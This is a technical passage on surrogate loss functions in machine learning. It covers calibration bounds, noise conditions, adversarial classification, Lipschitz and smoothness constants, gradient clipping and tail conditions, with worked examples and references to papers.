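The second-order expansion of the conditional surrogate risk around zero has a minimum θ²ℓ'(0)²/(2ℓ''(0)) below ℓ(0), so ψ(θ) is approximately θ²ℓ'(0)²/(2ℓ''(0)). For the logistic loss, ℓ'(0) is −0.5 and ℓ''(0) is 0.25, which gives θ²/2. A small excess surrogate risk therefore gives a tighter bound on excess classification error when the loss has a steeper slope or less curvature at zero. Zhong proves a square-root rate near zero for smooth margin-based losses. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief that a smooth loss cannot have a linear bound.

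The formula doesn't cover losses with ℓ''(0) = 0, so a smooth loss can fall outside it by being linear around zero. Such a loss existed for binary classification long before 2025. Bartlett and colleagues discuss the loss used in distance-weighted discrimination, Marron and Todd's 2002 method. With its parameter set to 1, the loss at margin z is 2 − z for z below 1 and 1/z above. It is convex, decreasing and smooth, and a classifier's excess error never exceeds its excess surrogate risk.

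Cao and colleagues give a general recipe for constructing what they call convolutional Fenchel–Young losses, for any problem with finitely many possible predictions, such as multiclass classification. They start from a convex function of the class probabilities, such as the negative entropy behind cross-entropy, and add a term built from the task's error measure. The resulting loss is convex and smooth, and a model's excess error is at most N times its excess surrogate risk, where N is the number of possible predictions.

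For two classes and the entropy, with z as the label times the difference between the two class scores, their formula works out to

- log(1 + exp(1 − z)) for z > 1,
- log 2 + ½ − z/2 for z between −1 and 1,
- 1 + log(1 + exp(−1 − z)) for z < −1.

This is the logistic loss split at zero, with a straight segment of slope −½ inserted from −1 to 1. Its ψ-transform is the logistic one plus θ/2, so an excess risk of 0.02 gives an excess error of at most 0.039. The class probability q can still be recovered from the best score, which is 1 plus the log-odds when q > ½. The loss meets the conditions of Frei and colleagues, except that its second derivative jumps at −1 and 1.

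The drawback is the flat curvature between −1 and 1. Strong convexity, which means curving by at least a fixed amount, is one of the properties that speed up optimisation. Cao and colleagues note that their losses cannot have it, because an earlier theorem by Frongillo and Waggoner shows that no loss can be smooth, be strongly convex around the decision boundary and have a linear bound.

### Inputs with clear labels

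The worst case for the logistic loss occurs at inputs with nearly random labels, because predicting the wrong sign there increases the loss only slightly. The bounds improve if the data contain few such inputs.

The simplest assumption of this kind is Massart's noise condition: q is at least a distance δ from one half at almost every input. Then θ is at least 2δ everywhere. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the ratio ψ(θ)/θ never decreases, so θ ≤ ψ(θ) · 2δ/ψ(2δ) at each input. Averaging over the inputs with the wrong prediction gives

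excess error ≤ (2δ/ψ(2δ)) · excess risk.

*H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) derives this constant for the squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses. If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 0.7, then δ = 0.2 and the logistic constant is 4.9. An excess risk of 0.02 then limits the excess error to 0.097 instead of 0.20, and an excess risk of 0.0002 limits it to 0.001 instead of 0.02. If the labels are certain, δ is 0.5 and the constant is 1/log 2, or 1.44.

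A milder condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, accepts some inputs near one half but limits their number. For small ε, the share of inputs with q within ε of one half, but not exactly at it, is at most a constant times ε^β. Bartlett and colleagues split the wrongly predicted inputs at a threshold on θ. Below the threshold, each input adds little excess error, and the condition limits how many there are. Above it, the linear argument from the last paragraph applies. Balancing the two parts gives, for losses with ψ of the order θ²,

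excess error ≤ constant · (excess risk)^((1 + β)/(2 + β)).

The exponent is ½ with no restriction (β = 0), 2/3 if β = 1, and approaches 1 as β grows. Training does not require knowing β. The hinge loss has exponent 1 even at β = 0, so this refinement narrows its advantage.

Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, use the inequality for ReLU networks that minimise the average logistic loss on n training examples. They assume that q is locally a function of the input that networks approximate well. The excess error then falls at the rate n^(−(1 + β)/(3(2 + β))), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the number of input coordinates. The exponent is −2/9 for β = 1 and stays above −1/3 however large β is. Their lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better over the same set of distributions. The result applies to the network with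 the lowest average loss and does not establish whether gradient descent finds that network.

### When the classifier cannot be any function

All the bounds so far compare a classifier with the best function of any kind, which can mislead when the classifier must be linear. In the earlier example, with three training points at x = 1 and one at x = 10, the weight that minimises the logistic loss gets three of the four points wrong, even though the loss is calibrated and a positive weight gets only one wrong. The ψ bound still holds. An unrestricted function could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the trained classifier's excess risk is 0.63, and the bound on its excess error is 0.98.

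Awasthi and colleagues replace the comparison with the best function by a comparison within the class H of classifiers under consideration, such as linear classifiers with bounded weights. Their H-consistency bounds have the form

T(E + M₀₁) ≤ G + M.

E is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest error rate in the class, and G is its average surrogate loss minus the lowest average surrogate loss in the class. T plays the role of ψ. M₀₁ and M are the minimizability gaps of the zero-one loss and the surrogate. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) describes this gap as the lowest average loss in the class minus the average over inputs of the lowest loss the class can reach at each input. The gap is zero if the class contains all functions.

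In the four-point example, G is zero because no weight has a lower logistic loss, and E is 0.5. The problem comes entirely from the gap M. A linear classifier can make the loss at x = 1 or at x = 10 as small as desired, but not both, so M is 0.63 and M₀₁ is 0.25. The inequality holds but gives no assurance about the trained classifier. A small excess risk within a restricted class therefore guarantees few extra errors only if the gap is also small.

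T also depends on the hypothesis class. Awasthi and colleagues derive it for linear classifiers w·x + b, where inputs have length at most 1 and |b| ≤ B. At the origin the score is b, so its absolute value is at most B whatever the weights.

For the hinge loss, T(θ) = min(B, 1)θ. Reducing B from 1 to 0.5 doubles the bound on the error, because scores at the origin can no longer reach 1, the best hinge score. For the logistic loss, T equals ψ as long as θ is at most (exp(B) − 1)/(exp(B) + 1), which is 0.245 for B = 0.5. If G + M is 0.02, the same reduction in B raises the hinge bound from 0.02 to 0.04 and leaves the logistic bound at 0.20. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the same formulas hold with B replaced by ΛB, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights.

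Zhong's thesis extends these results to multiclass classification and finds the same square-root rate for smooth losses in restricted function classes, so the choice between these losses depends on their gaps. Zhong also cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that were consistent for the function class in use, but not for all functions, performed much better than a loss that was consistent for all functions.

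Cao and colleagues defend the older comparison with all functions because very large networks are expressive enough for it. This is reasonable when a network can set the scores of different inputs almost independently, since the gap then shrinks. The argument does not help with linear classifiers, where wrong labels cause problems covered later.

### Inputs that an adversary can change

The general guarantee for convex losses no longer holds in adversarial classification, where an adversary may move each input by a distance of up to r before the classifier sees it. A prediction counts as an error if any point within r of the input gets the wrong label. The matching surrogate is the highest loss over those points.

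Frank's paper starts from the known result that a loss is consistent for every distribution in this setting exactly when C\*(½) < ℓ(0). This means that when both labels are equally likely at an input, some nonzero score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss can satisfy this, because convexity makes the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) at least ℓ(0).

In the counterexample, both classes are equally common and spread evenly over a ball of radius r around the origin. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, and no classifier does better. Suppose instead that a classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where it is −1/n. The adversary can move any input to the origin or to a point beside it, whichever gives the wrong label, so the adversarial error rate is 1. The highest loss the adversary can cause is ℓ(−1/n) for both labels,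 so the adversarial surrogate risk is also ℓ(−1/n). As n grows, this risk approaches ℓ(0), the lowest possible here with a convex loss. For the logistic loss and n = 100, the risk is 0.698 against a minimum of 0.693.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2021), in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial error of linear classifiers. If the weight vector has length 1, moving an input by r changes the score by at most r, so every margin up to r counts as an error. When the label is close to random, a convex loss pushes scores towards zero, where the adversary can flip their sign. In one example with r = 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4 per cent of the points close enough to the boundary for the adversary to move them across it, compared with 1.2 per cent under a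 shifted ramp loss, which is not convex.

Awasthi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about quantitative bounds. For linear classifiers and one-hidden-layer networks, any distribution-free bound that a convex loss gives on the excess adversarial error is at least one half, however small the excess surrogate risk. The ordinary sigmoid loss fails in the same way, because the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) is always ℓ(0). Losses that work include a sigmoid shifted to the right and the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − z/ρ)), which is constant for z ≤ 0 and for z ≥ ρ.

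These failures depend on unusual data. For distributions with a density, Frank showed earlier that convex losses such as the logistic loss are consistent exactly when the best adversarial classifier is unique, in the sense that any classifier between two best classifiers is also best. In the counterexample, "always +1" and "always −1" are both best, but the classifier that differs from "always +1" only at the origin lies between them and is not best.

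The 2025 paper adds rates. If the data, after the adversary's best attack, satisfy a version of Massart's condition, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess adversarial risk, including for convex losses. Frank also gives a distribution-dependent bound that holds whenever the loss is consistent for that distribution. Whether these bounds are the best possible is an open problem.

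## Lipschitz continuity

A surrogate loss ℓ is Lipschitz with constant L, or L-Lipschitz, if for all margins u and v

|ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)| ≤ L|u − v|.

A differentiable loss is L-Lipschitz exactly when the absolute value of its slope never exceeds L. A convex, decreasing loss gets no flatter as the margin decreases, so the smallest possible L is the limit of the slope's absolute value as the margin goes to minus infinity. For the logistic loss, that limit is 1. The hinge loss is also 1-Lipschitz despite its corner, because its slopes on either side are −1 and 0. Since the label is +1 or −1, a change in the score changes the margin by the same absolute amount, so the loss has the same Lipschitz constant with respect to either.

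The theorem of Frei and colleagues requires L = 1, but this only fixes the scale. Dividing an L-Lipschitz loss by L makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves the bound "error rate ≤ slope risk / |ℓ'(0)|" unchanged, because L cancels. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe list a Lipschitz constant of 2 for the logistic loss because they write it as log(1 + exp(−2z)).

### Score or probability

Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the score but not in the predicted probability, so papers that differentiate with respect to different variables disagree about whether it meets the condition. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses the score and gives binary cross-entropy a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ng, Wu and Yip (2023), who study the stability of training for networks on hypergraphs, use the predicted probability and state that the condition fails.

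For a label of +1 with predicted probability p, the derivative of the loss −log p in p is −1/p, which has no bound as p approaches zero. The derivative of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss in the score is

−(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p),

which never exceeds 1 in size. The sigmoid flattens as fast as the logarithm steepens.

| Score | p | Slope in p | Change in p per unit of score | Slope in the score |
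|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 149 | 0.0066 | 0.993 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 22,027 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |

*DirMixE* (2024), on image recognition with very uneven class sizes, states that cross-entropy alone is not Lipschitz, but its composition with the softmax, the multiclass version of the sigmoid, is.

Papers that treat the loss as a function of the probability have to keep the probability away from zero. *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) assumes that every predicted probability is at least ε and obtains the Lipschitz constant 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. Ng and colleagues suggest clipping or rescaling the probability. Clipping at ε = 0.01 makes the loss flat wherever the margin is below about −4.6, so a badly misclassified example contributes no gradient in training, and the loss is no longer convex in the score.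 These adjustments are unnecessary if the loss is differentiated with respect to the score.

### Smoothness and the weights

A loss is smooth if its slope is itself Lipschitz. For a twice-differentiable loss, this means that some constant β bounds the second derivative. The second derivative of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when the margin z is zero. The hinge loss is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at z = 1.

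| Loss | Lipschitz constant | Smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1/4 |
| Hinge | 1 | none |
| Squared | none | 2 |
| Squared hinge | none | 2 |
| Exponential | none | none |

Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent:

ℓ(v) ≤ ℓ(u) + ℓ'(u)(v − u) + (β/2)(v − u)².

Toure and Stephens note that this inequality makes gradient steps of size up to 1/β safe. The conditions of Frei and colleagues require a second derivative to exist but do not bound it.

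A loss that is Lipschitz in the score need not be Lipschitz in the network's weights. The gradient with respect to the weights has length |ℓ'(z)| · ‖∇f(x)‖, the loss's slope times the length of the score's gradient. For a linear classifier, ∇f(x) is the input x, so the logistic loss on an input of length 10 has Lipschitz constant 10 in the weights. If inputs can be arbitrarily long, no single constant works for all of them. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) confirms that the gradient length has this product form for linear models with multiclass cross-entropy.

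For the earlier model with score a·b·x, the logistic loss has no Lipschitz constant in the weights, even on one input. At x = 1 and weights (a, b) = (100, 0), the margin is 0 and the logistic slope is 0.5, but the gradient has length 50, and this length grows in proportion to a when b stays at 0. A theorem that assumes a loss Lipschitz in the weights therefore restricts the network as well as the loss. Ng and colleagues prefer conditions on the loss alone because they are easier to check. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) lists separate constants for losses and for the network's layers.

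### One mislabelled example

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the gradient from one example has norm at most L‖∇f(x)‖, however wrong the prediction is. This limits the influence of any single example on training, and the network proof later uses it to bound the length of each SGD step.

Suppose a classifier correctly gives an input a score of 5, but the input is mislabelled as −1, so its margin is −5. The last column of the table gives the number of correctly classified examples with margin 0.5 whose loss slopes add up to that of the mislabelled one.

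| Loss | Loss at −5 | Slope at −5 | Slope at −10 | Examples at 0.5 to match −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2.6 |
| Hinge | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 36 | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Squared hinge | 36 | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Exponential | 148 | 148 | 22,026 | 245 |

A single SGD step on a mislabelled example shows the difference. Let the classifier have one weight, w = 5, let the example have x = 1 and the wrong label, −1, and let the step size be 0.1. The logistic and hinge losses both lower w to about 4.9, and the squared and squared hinge losses lower it to 3.8. The exponential loss lowers it to −9.8, so the classifier then gets every correctly labelled example wrong. If the next example has x = 1 and the correct label, +1, its margin is −9.8, where the exponential loss has a slope of magnitude about 18,800, and the step raises w to about 1,870.

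### Clipping and straight lines

The squared, squared hinge and exponential losses are not Lipschitz, but each becomes Lipschitz if the scores stay within a fixed range. For margins between −B and B, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe give Lipschitz constants of exp(B) for the exponential loss and 2(B + 1) for the other two. The table's values of 148 and 12 are these constants at B = 5.

If the scores have no limit, the usual fix is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* that, for a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss curve with a straight line wherever it is steeper than τ/‖x‖. Capping the slope at τ instead of clipping the whole gradient gives one modified loss for all inputs, which they call a Huberised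 loss after Huber's loss for regression. It equals the original loss at margins above the point where the steepness reaches τ, and follows the tangent at that point for smaller margins.

For the exponential loss with τ = 1, the tangent touches at z = 0, so the new loss is

- exp(−z) for z ≥ 0,
- 1 − z for z < 0.

The mislabelled example at −5 now has a loss of 6 and a slope of magnitude 1, as with the hinge loss. For the squared hinge loss with τ = 2, the line 1 − 2z replaces the loss below z = 0, and halving the result makes it 1-Lipschitz. The squared loss needs a second line on the right because its slope also grows without limit there.

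Huberising a loss preserves classification calibration. The loss stays convex, and the magnitude of its slope at zero is the smaller of τ and the original magnitude, so it is still positive. However, if τ is below the original magnitude, the loss becomes linear around zero, and the class probability can no longer be recovered from the best score.

Gradient clipping is less effective when a training step averages over several examples. For example, a batch of 100 might contain 99 correctly labelled examples at a margin of 0.5 and one mislabelled example at a margin of about −5, with score gradients of equal length and the mislabelled example pulling the weights in the opposite direction to the rest. Under the exponential loss, the 99 contribute about 60 to the summed gradient and the mislabelled one contributes 148. Clipping the sum shortens the step but leaves it pointing in the wrong direction.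 Huberising the loss caps the mislabelled example's contribution at 1 before the sum is taken.

Menon and colleagues also clip the derivative with respect to the probability, 1/p, and leave the sigmoid unchanged. With a cap of 10, the slope with respect to the score at a margin of −5 falls to 10 × 0.0066, or 0.066. This loss levels off at large negative margins, so it is no longer convex. A later section explains why the convex repair does not make a linear classifier robust to wrong labels.

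### From the complexity of scores to the complexity of losses

A bound on a classifier's error on new data has to allow for how flexible the class of possible classifiers is. One measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity. Draw n inputs, give each a random sign εᵢ, and find the function in the class F whose scores agree best with the signs:

Rₙ(F) = average of the largest |(1/n) Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ)| over f in F.

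The average runs over the inputs and the signs. The quantity that matters for generalisation is the complexity of the losses, not of the scores, and the contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand connects the two. As Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin state it, if the loss is c-Lipschitz in the score and is zero at a score of zero, then

Rₙ(losses) ≤ 2c · Rₙ(F).

If a loss ℓ is Lipschitz with constant c, the losses of two classifiers on the same example differ by at most c times the difference between their scores. Subtracting ℓ(0) from the loss satisfies the requirement that it be zero at a score of zero, and this shift adds at most ℓ(0)/√n to the complexity, or 0.693/√n for the logistic loss. The zero-one loss has no such constant, because its value can differ by 1 between scores that are arbitrarily close, such as 0.001 and −0.001.

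The generalisation bound then takes three steps for the logistic loss. First, the error rate is at most the average loss on new data divided by log 2. Secondly, the average loss on new data exceeds the training average by at most 2Rₙ(losses), plus a term for chance. This step needs the losses to lie in a bounded range. Thirdly, contraction replaces the complexity of the losses with that of the scores. Together,

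error rate ≤ (training loss + 4Rₙ(F) + 1.39/√n + chance term) / log 2.

Consider networks with one hidden layer whose d inputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose hidden units use a 1-Lipschitz function that is zero at zero and has values between −1 and 1. Let the absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to at most B, and the absolute output weights to at most k, so that scores lie between −k and k. Scaling up the theorem that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give for k = 1,

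Rₙ(F) ≤ kB√(2 log(2d)/n).

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. With d = 100, B = 2, k = 5 and a million training examples, 4Rₙ(F) is at most 0.130, the shift adds 0.001, and the chance term is 0.008 at 99 per cent confidence. A network with a training loss of 0.10 then has an average loss of at most 0.24 on new data and an error rate of at most 35 per cent. The bound is loose, but it holds for every network in the class.

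For steeper losses, the same calculation gives bounds above 1, which are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. On scores between −5 and 5, the exponential loss has a Lipschitz constant of 148, which raises the complexity term from 0.130 to about 19. The squared loss raises it to about 1.6.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give an extreme example of the gap between scores and signs. They add a small ripple, α sin x, to the ReLU and build a two-unit network with a single weight w, whose score is 2α sin(wx) when wx is at least α. There are sets of whole-number inputs, of any size, for which some w produces any given labelling, so counting errors gives no useful bound. But with α = 0.01 the scores never exceed 0.02 in size, and neither does their Rademacher complexity. Even a perfect fit gives no useful guarantee for this network, because its logistic loss cannot fall below 0.683 and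 the bound on its error rate stays above 98 per cent.

For the squared loss, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin show that if a network fits noisy training labels exactly, a bound of this type on its excess risk stays at or above a positive constant, however many examples there are. Some such networks still predict well, so their accuracy needs another explanation.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a network gives one score per class, and the softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its derivative is p_y − 1 in the correct class's score and pₖ in each other score. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

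(1 − p_y)² + Σ pₖ² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (Σ pₖ)² = 2(1 − p_y)² ≤ 2,

where the sums run over the wrong classes. So softmax cross-entropy is √2-Lipschitz, and the gradient comes close to that length when nearly all the probability is on one wrong class. With two classes, the binary score is s₁ − s₂, which can change by √2 when the pair (s₁, s₂) moves a distance of 1. The constants 1 and √2 thus describe the same loss.

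Other published constants come from looser arguments or different ways of measuring distance. *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks* (2024) obtains 2 from the triangle inequality. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) proves √2 for Euclidean distance and 2 when distance is the largest change in any one score. Dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax also divides the constant by that temperature, so a temperature of 0.1 increases the constant from √2 to about 14.

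Toure and Stephens use the constant to bound how much compressing a linear classifier can change its loss. If a simpler weight matrix differs from the original by 0.1 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), then on an input of length 1 the scores change by at most 0.1 and the loss by at most 0.14.

The smoothness constant of softmax cross-entropy is 1/2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives it by noting that the curvature in a unit direction v is the variance of v's entries under the probabilities p. The entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a quantity confined to a range of width r has variance at most r²/4, so the curvature is at most 1/2. Two classes with probability 1/2 each reach this bound. Toure and Stephens give a maximum of 1/4, which is correct for a single binary score but too small for the softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*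 (2025) notes that the literature has often used 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

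## The slope on correctly classified points

The Lipschitz condition limits the weight of an example that the classifier gets wrong. The fifth condition on the list limits the weight of an example that it gets right:

−ℓ'(z) ≤ 1/z for every z ≥ 1.

Frei and colleagues include the condition to keep the slope risk, through which they bound the error rate, from being large on correct predictions.

### Margin times slope

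Multiplying both sides by z gives z · (−ℓ'(z)) ≤ 1 for z ≥ 1. The other conditions extend this to the remaining margins. For z between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 1, so the product is at most z. For z ≤ 0, the slope is nonnegative, so the product is zero or negative. Therefore

z · (−ℓ'(z)) ≤ 1 for every z.

Correctly classified examples must have less and less effect on the weight updates as their margins grow. If the margin doubles, the largest slope allowed halves. The proof in the next section uses this bound on the product of margin and slope to limit how fast the weights grow.

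For the logistic loss, the product is z / (1 + exp(z)). It is largest where (z − 1) exp(z) = 1, at z ≈ 1.278. There exp(z) = 1/(z − 1), so the product equals z − 1, or about 0.278. The product is therefore never more than 28 per cent of what the condition allows.

| Loss | Largest value of z · (−ℓ'(z)) | Margin where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.278 | 1.278 |
| Exponential | 0.368 | 1 |
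| Squared hinge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | no limit | none |

The hinge loss only just meets the condition, because the product of margin and slope can reach the limit of 1. Below the corner at z = 1, the slope is 1 and the product equals z. Above the corner, the product is zero. At the corner, any slope between the one-sided values 0 and 1 gives a product of at most 1. The exponential and squared hinge losses also meet the condition, although neither is Lipschitz, because their slopes are unbounded only at negative margins.

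### Temperature, and why the limit is 1

Stretching the logistic curve sideways makes the slope fall more slowly. For a temperature T > 0, take

ℓ(z) = T log(1 + exp(−z/T)), with slope 1 / (1 + exp(z/T)).

This loss meets the first four conditions for every T, since the slope is always between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With u = z/T, the product of margin and slope is T · u / (1 + exp(u)), which has a maximum of 0.278 T at a margin of 1.278 T. The fifth condition therefore holds only for T up to 1/0.278, or about 3.59. At T = 10, an example with a margin of 12.8 has a slope of 0.218, which exceeds the limit of 0.078 at that margin.

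(Training code usually divides the score by T without multiplying the loss by T. The slope is then smaller by a factor of T, and the largest product is 0.278 at every temperature.)

The 1 on the right-hand side is a convenience, and any finite constant C would do, so nothing special happens to training at T = 3.59. In the proof of Frei and colleagues, a constant C above 1 requires at most about C times as many training steps and leaves the bound on the error rate unchanged. Dividing the loss by C would restore the limit of 1, but it would also reduce the slope at zero, and their error bound is inversely proportional to that slope.

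A high temperature makes the slope risk less informative. If every example has a margin of 2, the true error rate is zero, but the bound "error rate ≤ slope risk / |ℓ'(0)|" gives 24 per cent for the ordinary logistic loss and 73 per cent at T = 3.59. As T grows further, the loss approaches a straight line of slope ½, apart from an added constant, and no finite C is large enough for a straight line.

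### The linear loss

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proposed the linear loss, 1 − z, under the name "unhinged loss" for training when some labels are wrong. It is convex, twice differentiable, decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, and its slope at zero has magnitude 1, so it meets the other four conditions. It fails this one because its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere. Every classifier therefore has a slope risk of exactly 1, whether it is always right or always wrong, and the bound shows only that the error rate is at most 1.

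Training suffers as well. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed separable data, with no wrong labels, on which the best linear classifier under this loss has an error rate of one half. Here is one case of their construction, with all labels equal to +1:

| Share of the data | Input x | Margin with w = (1, 0) | Margin with w = (0.288, 0.200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.288 |
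| 1/4 | (0.05, 0.999) | 0.05 | 0.214 |
| 1/2 | (0.05, −0.1) | 0.05 | −0.006 |

The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly. The average linear loss of weights w is 1 − w·m, where m is the average of y x over the data, so among weight vectors of a fixed length, the one in the direction of m has the lowest loss. Here m is (0.288, 0.200), and using it as the weights misclassifies the third group. Scaled to length 1, it has an average loss of 0.65, compared with 0.71 for (1, 0).

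Longer training does not help, because the gradient of the linear loss is −m for all weights and gradient descent from zero only moves further along m. Long and Servedio point out that raising the margin of a correctly classified example lowers this loss as much as raising the margin of a misclassified one.

The first step of gradient descent with the logistic loss goes in the same direction, because every slope is 0.5 at w = 0. Later steps differ. Once the first two groups reach margins of 1.5, their slopes have fallen to 0.18, while the slope on the third group is still about 0.5, so a further step raises the third group's margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for the logistic loss and others like it, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size eventually classifies every example in such a data set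 correctly.

The lack of any limit on the product also affects networks. Suppose the earlier model with score a·b·x is trained on one example with x = 1 and label +1, with starting weights (1, 1) and a step size of 0.1. Under the linear loss, each step multiplies both weights by 1.1, and the margin after 50 steps is about 13,800, compared with about 3.1 under the logistic loss.

In *On the Dynamics Under the Unhinged Loss and Beyond*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) study deep networks with the linear loss because its constant slope lets them solve the training equations exactly. They treat the last layer's inputs as free variables and find that these inputs and the weights grow without limit unless something constrains them. They report that the linear loss, with added regularisation and adjusted learning rates, achieves accuracy comparable to that of cross-entropy.

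The linear loss fails here for a reason other than calibration, and it can still be useful. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if scores can be any function with values between −B and B, where B ≥ 1, the excess error is at most the excess linear loss. They also find that the linear loss can give the same classifier as the hinge loss. Suppose that no input is longer than R and that training adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ ≥ R². The best weights under the linear loss are m/λ, whose length is at most R/λ, so no margin exceeds R²/λ ≤ 1. The hinge and linear losses are identical at such margins, so they have the same solution. The fifth condition makes a difference only once margins exceed 1.

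### How weak the condition is

A loss whose slope is exactly 1/z at large margins passes the test. One example is

- 1 − z for z ≤ 1,
- −log z for z > 1.

This loss, which equals −log z for margins z ≥ 1, is −2.3 at a margin of 10 and −6.9 at a margin of 1,000, and it falls without limit. Its second derivative jumps at z = 1, but a decreasing loss whose slope has magnitude 1 / (1 + log(1 + exp(z))) also falls without limit and meets all five conditions exactly. The conditions therefore do not require a surrogate to be nonnegative, or even bounded below. Soudry and colleagues assume a positive loss that tends to zero, but note that a lower bound is enough, because adding a constant to such a loss makes it tend to zero. This does not work for −log z, which has no lower bound.

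The reverse implication is more useful. If a convex, decreasing loss is nonnegative, it satisfies the condition with C = ℓ(0). The tangent at a margin z > 0 lies on or below the graph at zero, so

ℓ(0) ≥ ℓ(z) + z · (−ℓ'(z)),

and since ℓ(z) ≥ 0, the product is at most ℓ(0). That value is 0.693 for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss, so both pass without any search for a maximum. For nonnegative surrogates, then, the condition only sets a scale. It excludes losses like the linear one, which fall towards minus infinity too fast.

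### Exponential tails, polynomial tails and self-bounding losses

Theorems about the later stages of training often need to know more about the slope at large margins. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, define two kinds of tail, each with some positive constants a and b. A loss has an exponential tail if

ℓ(z) / (a exp(−bz)) → 1 as z → ∞,

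and a polynomial tail if

−ℓ'(z) / (a z^(−b)) → 1 as z → ∞.

The first definition refers to the loss and the second to its slope. If a convex loss has an exponential tail, so does its slope, with ab in place of a. The logistic loss has an exponential tail with a = b = 1.

Soudry and colleagues use a stricter version, the "tight exponential tail". It requires positive constants such that, at all large enough margins,

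c(1 − exp(−μ₋z)) exp(−az) ≤ −ℓ'(z) ≤ c(1 + exp(−μ₊z)) exp(−az).

The relative gap between the slope and a pure exponential must shrink exponentially fast as the margin z grows. A slope of (1 + 1/z) exp(−z) at large margins meets the definition of Ji and colleagues but not this requirement, because 1/z shrinks too slowly.

A loss is self-bounding if, for some constant C,

−ℓ'(z) ≤ C ℓ(z) for every z.

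The logistic loss satisfies the self-bounding inequality, −ℓ'(z) ≤ C · ℓ(z), with C = 1. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) also limit curvature by requiring that, if the margin moves from z by a distance d < 1, the loss rises above its tangent at z by at most C · (−ℓ'(z)) · d². They define an exponential tail by the reverse of the self-bounding inequality, ℓ(z) ≤ C · (−ℓ'(z)) for z ≥ 0. This implies that ℓ(z) ≤ ℓ(0) exp(−z/C). At positive margins, the logistic loss is between 1 and 1.39 times the magnitude of its slope.

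The definition of Wu and colleagues also includes losses that fall faster than any exponential. The squared hinge loss satisfies it with C = ½, although the loss is zero above a margin of 1. The squared hinge loss does not have an exponential tail as Ji and colleagues define it, and we use their definition below.

For convex, decreasing losses, with any finite constant allowed in the 1/z condition, these implications hold:

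- An exponential tail implies the 1/z condition, because z exp(−bz) is bounded for z ≥ 1.
- Self-bounding implies the 1/z condition. The slope is nonnegative, so a self-bounding loss must be nonnegative too, and the tangent argument applies.
- An exponential tail implies self-bounding if the loss is also Lipschitz. At large margins the ratio of slope to loss approaches b. At smaller margins the slope is at most L and the loss stays above some positive number.
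- A polynomial tail implies the 1/z condition exactly when b ≥ 1. If b > 1, the loss has a finite limit, and a Lipschitz loss of this kind is self-bounding once a constant has been added to make the limit zero.

A loss cannot have both kinds of tail. The next table gives examples that separate the conditions.

| Loss | 1/z condition | Self-bounding | Exponential tail | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
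| Logistic | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 − z for z ≤ 0; 1/(1 + z) for z > 0 | yes | yes | no | b = 2 |
| Hinge | yes | no | no | no |
| 1 − z for z ≤ 1; −log z for z > 1 | yes | no | no | b = 1 |
| 1 − z for z ≤ 1; 2 − 2√z for z > 1 | no | no | no | b = ½ |
| exp(z² − z) for z < 0; exp(−z) for z ≥ 0 | yes | no | yes | no |

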